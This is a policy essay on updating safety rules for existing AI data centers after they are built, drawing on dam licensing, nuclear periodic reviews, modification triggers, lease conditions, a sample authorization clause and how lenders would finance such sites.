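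The same problem could arise if a company spread one training run over two linked data centers and only one of them had a reopener clause.

A reopener clause also leaves the regulator free to do nothing. PacifiCorp ran dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California under a 50-year license that expired in 2006, and then under annual licenses. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which depends partly on the river's trout, asked FERC in 2007 for minimum flows and limits on how quickly water levels could change. FERC refused, saying it would add conditions only for "unanticipated, serious impacts", and it found the trout to be thriving despite some harm. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2010). An AI regulator that applied the same test would have trouble acting on a danger that people had predicted but not yet seen.

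### Regular safety reviews

The French government authorizes nuclear plants for an unlimited period, but operators must carry out an in-depth safety review every ten years. EU law similarly requires operators to reassess each plant at least every ten years, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), which governments strengthened in 2014 after the Fukushima accident. The directive's main safety objective, to prevent accidents and large releases of radiation, applies in full to new plants. For existing plants, it serves as the reference for "reasonably practicable safety improvements", so operators must keep improving old plants but do not have to bring them fully up to the standard for new ones.

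One upgrade from this process deals with molten fuel. The fourth review of France's 32 oldest reactors, which started up between 1977 and 1987, compared them with the EPR, a much newer design. If the fuel in an EPR melts through the reactor vessel, the plant can spread it out and cool it before it burns through the concrete floor. The operator, EDF, proposed adding a version of this system to the old reactors, along with a heat exchanger that cools the building without releasing radioactive gas. In February 2021 the regulator made the main improvements compulsory and also required stronger walls around the area where the fuel would spread, according to ASN's *Nuclear Power Plants Going Beyond 40 Years* (2021).

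EDF must do most of the work while each reactor is shut for its ten-yearly inspection. It must finish the rest within five years of the reactor's review report, or six years for the first seven reactors. If EDF decides that it cannot make the changes for technical or economic reasons, it must close the reactor.

These reviews are expensive. In July 2025 the regulator, now called ASNR (2025), set conditions for the next group of 20 reactors. EDF estimated the cost at 6 billion euros, or 300 million per reactor, according to Reuters' *EDF to Spend Estimated $7 Billion on Extending Life of Nuclear Plants* (2025).

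Periodic reviews are also slow. The work on France's oldest reactors includes protections against extreme hazards that the regulator, ASN, first ordered in 2012. The last of those reactors is due for its review in 2031, so the work could continue into the mid-2030s. ASN accepts that the old reactors will still be less safe than an EPR. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, argued in *Frankreich* (2021) that they even fall short of ASN's own stated requirements.

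Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI, since an owner would wear out about two sets of chips in that time. A two-year cycle fits better. At recent growth rates, the hardware running at one review would make up only about 15 percent of the total by the next.

Making sure that the reviews happen is harder. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives and found five that both gathered new evidence and used it to revise old rules. In six other cases an agency had promised to review its rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews took place. Their survey was informal and may have missed some programs.

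Outsiders usually forced agencies to adopt the successful programs. Congress, for example, told the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency often ran late, and some reviews began only after lawsuits, but the reviews changed policy a good deal. The standard for particles in the air first covered visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometers, and later those under 2.5, as scientists learned that the smallest did the most harm.

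All five programs also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. An AI law could likewise set the review dates itself, let outsiders sue if the regulator misses one, and have a separate technical body assess the evidence.

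Some AI laws already include reviews. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the reviews may lead to what McCray and colleagues call "learning without changing". The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission adjust the computing threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

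### What would count as modifying an AI cluster?

A modification trigger could catch big changes between reviews. The obvious tests for such changes in an AI cluster, a group of linked chips that work together, are all easy to game in their simplest form.

| Change | Simple test | How an owner could game it | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips replaced | More than 20% of chips in a year | Replace fewer chips with much faster ones | Total computing power up 25% since a fixed date |
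| Power added | Maximum demand up 10% | Install more efficient chips, or expand next door under another name | Count all linked sites under common control |
| Larger training run | More than 10^26 operations | Stop just short, or split the run into stages | Add up all computing that went into the model, and test what it can do |

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and its owner replaces 19,000 of them with chips that are five times as fast. The change stays under the 20 percent test, but the cluster's computing power rises by 76 percent. Measuring computing power solves this only if the regulator compares it with the level on a fixed date. If the baseline resets every year, an owner who adds 19 percent annually doubles the cluster's computing power in four years without ever reaching a 20 percent trigger.

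Power use is easier to check, because the utility meters it. But if a site matched OpenAI's 2025 gain in computing per megawatt every year, it could do about 2.4 times as much computing after three years without using more electricity.

The size of a training run is the measure closest to the concern behind a safety rule, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. A developer could train a model in stages at different sites and report each stage separately. SB 53 prevents the simplest version of this by counting later fine-tuning toward its threshold. A threshold can also miss powerful models whose developers aren't trying to avoid it, as some of Anthropic's 2026 models show, so the regulator also needs to test what a model can do.

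An owner has less reason to game a trigger if crossing it costs less. Under the Clean Air Act, a modified plant could need a full permit and a scrubber. Under the water permit rules, "material and substantial alterations" let the regulator change only the conditions that the alteration affects. An AI rule could work the same way:

- new chips would need the current hardware protections, such as tamper-resistant cases;
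- extra power would require an electrical cutoff for the new equipment;
- a larger run would require stronger protection for the model's weights and a new shutdown test.

Security patches should not count as modifications, or the trigger would discourage changes that regulators want. The dam licenses offer a sensible model. They require owners to get approval before making substantial alterations, except in an emergency that threatens life, health or property.

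### Deadlines matched to the life of chips

A phase-in period lets owners comply when they would be replacing their equipment anyway. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress passed a 1990 law that phased out single-hull oil tankers by age and size, with the last due to leave US waters by 2015. The international schedule was too slow, and governments brought it forward twice, after the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* sank off France and Spain.

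Suppose a 2028 rule requires tamper-resistant cases immediately on newly installed chips, and by 2031 on older ones. An owner who installed chips in 2026 and expects to replace them after five years pays almost nothing extra. An owner who installed chips in early 2028 has to retrofit or replace them about two years early. The rule should go by installation date, not purchase date, so that companies cannot stockpile exempt chips before it takes effect. Requirements for software and procedures do not need such a long phase-in.

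### Duties on the operator, and conditions in leases

Rules on companies, such as SB 53, avoid most of the problems with existing buildings. They require repeated work from operators rather than one large retrofit, and the latest version applies to each new training run. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would work this way too. The main weakness is that a company can train elsewhere or through a subsidiary. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, which helps with subsidiaries but not with a developer that has no connection to California.

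Such a duty can also affect the building indirectly. For example, a law could bar developers from starting a large run at any site without a tested electrical cutoff. The landlord would have no new legal duty, but would have a strong reason to install a cutoff to keep its tenants.

A government that leases out its land can put safety conditions in the contract. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure planned to do this on federal sites, with security standards and evaluations of the models companies developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July. Conditions already in a signed lease would be harder to remove, since both sides would have to agree.

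The lease also has to reserve enough power for the government to change the rules. Two oil companies paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina that required them to follow future regulations under certain named laws. Congress then passed a different law that delayed their exploration. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had broken the contracts and had to return the money. A lease for an AI site should therefore require the operator to follow later statutes as well as later regulations. It could also give inspectors access to the site, as FERC's form gives federal officials free access to the dam.

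### A minimum that ignores cost

Under the nuclear rules, regulators disregard cost when requiring adequate protection but weigh it before requiring anything more. FERC makes a similar but rougher distinction for dams. Owners must follow any rule FERC makes to protect "life, health, or property", but FERC can order other changes only if they are "economically sound and in the public interest".

For AI, Congress would have to write the minimum itself, preferably in terms an inspector can test. An operator might have to show that it can halt any large training run within a set time, and that its security would stop criminal groups from stealing model weights. The regulator could raise the minimum later, but it would have to publish its reasons. Otherwise, it could avoid the cost test by calling every upgrade necessary.

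### A sample clause

The clause below would go in a federal authorization to carry out large training runs.

> 1. The operator must follow the Agency's current safety rules and any later statute, including rules that the Agency adopts after issuing this authorization.
> 2. The Agency may change these conditions after notice and a hearing. It must require the statutory safety minimum regardless of cost, and may require more if the added safety justifies the cost.
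> 3. The Agency must review these conditions every two years. If a review is more than six months late, the operating rules for new sites apply until the Agency finishes it.
> 4. If the Agency has credible evidence of a serious danger that it could not undo later, it may order the operator to stop specified computing at once for up to 30 days. It must hold a hearing within 10 days and may renew the order only on new written findings.
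> 5. No earlier approval, and no money the operator has spent, limits these powers.

The hearing described in the second paragraph protects other people as well as the owner. In July 2026 FERC changed a condition in a dam's new 40-year license that required water releases for whitewater boating on 32 days a year. New England's grid operator had warned that the releases would take 666 megawatts out of the region's morning supply, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Modifies Bear Swamp Hydropower License Condition Governing Whitewater Releases* (2026). Shutting down a large data center could also have side effects that the regulator had missed.

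The emergency power resembles one in France, where the nuclear regulator can suspend a reactor at any time if there is "serious and imminent danger". The sample clause leaves out "imminent" because nobody may know how soon a thief will use stolen weights. Under a similar power in American aviation law, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane it had already certified, in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Airlines could not fly it again until November 2020, and only after installing new flight control software. The FAA acted only after the second crash and after most other countries, which shows that a regulator may hesitate to use such a power. The case also shows that an emergency can last far longer than 30 days, which is why the clause allows renewals.

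The clause would also apply to the data center approved in 2024, because its operator would need the authorization for its next large run. But Congress would first have to pass a law requiring the authorization.

### Would anyone still lend the money?

An owner could reasonably object that no bank will finance a data center if the government can rewrite the conditions every two years. Two Wisconsin dam owners made a similar argument when their new licenses required them to build any fish passage the Interior Department might later order. They said they could not estimate the cost of an unknown structure at an unknown date. Power from one of the dams, Otter Rapids, was only about $1,000 a year cheaper than power from elsewhere, so almost any fish passage would have made the dam unprofitable.

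The Seventh Circuit upheld the licenses in *Wisconsin Public Service Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1994). The court took the worry about cost seriously but saw no sign that other dams had such thin margins. It also relied heavily on FERC's promise to hold a hearing before ordering anything. The opinion cites no evidence from lenders, so it does not settle whether the clause made borrowing harder.

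Other evidence suggests that lenders accept such terms. FERC's standard form lets owners mortgage their dams without permission, although it also lets FERC order changes later. Thousands of factories, power stations and sewage plants borrow money while relying on five-year water permits. EDF is investing billions in reactors that face a new review every ten years, but the French state owns EDF, so private lenders might be less patient. None of this shows how much a reopener adds to the interest rate, and the cost of upgrading a dam is easier to predict than the cost of complying with an AI safety rule.

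AI loans have the advantage of being short. In 2024 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, arranged a $7.5 billion loan backed by its chips and customer contracts and repayable over roughly five years. A lender on those terms would face two or three reviews, rather than the decades of uncertainty faced by a bank that finances a dam.

An example shows which of the clause's powers should worry a lender most. Suppose the owner of a $3 billion data center borrows $2 billion for five years at 9 percent and repays about $514 million a year. The site brings in $800 million a year and costs $80 million a year to run.

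| What happens in one year | Cash left for the lender | Cash for each $1 owed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $720 million | $1.40 |
| $60 million retrofit | $660 million | $1.28 |
| 30-day halt | $654 million | $1.27 |
| Retrofit and 30-day halt | $594 million | $1.16 |
| Retrofit and 90-day halt | $463 million | $0.90 |

The owner can pay for the retrofit and a short halt, but it misses payments if a long halt comes in the same year. In the table, a halt stops all income. But an order that stopped only large training runs would let the site keep serving customers, so the word "specified" in the clause matters a good deal to a bank.

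The objection is therefore weak against the two-year reviews and fairly strong against an emergency power with no limits. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by capping what the regulator can demand above the safety minimum, perhaps at 2 percent of the site's value in each review period. It could also require the regulator to notify lenders and give them time to fix a violation before revoking an authorization. Owners can protect themselves by keeping a cash reserve or writing leases that make the tenant pay for new safety rules. Owners would still bear the risk of a long shutdown over a real danger, and lenders who charge more for that risk would give them a reason to build safer sites.
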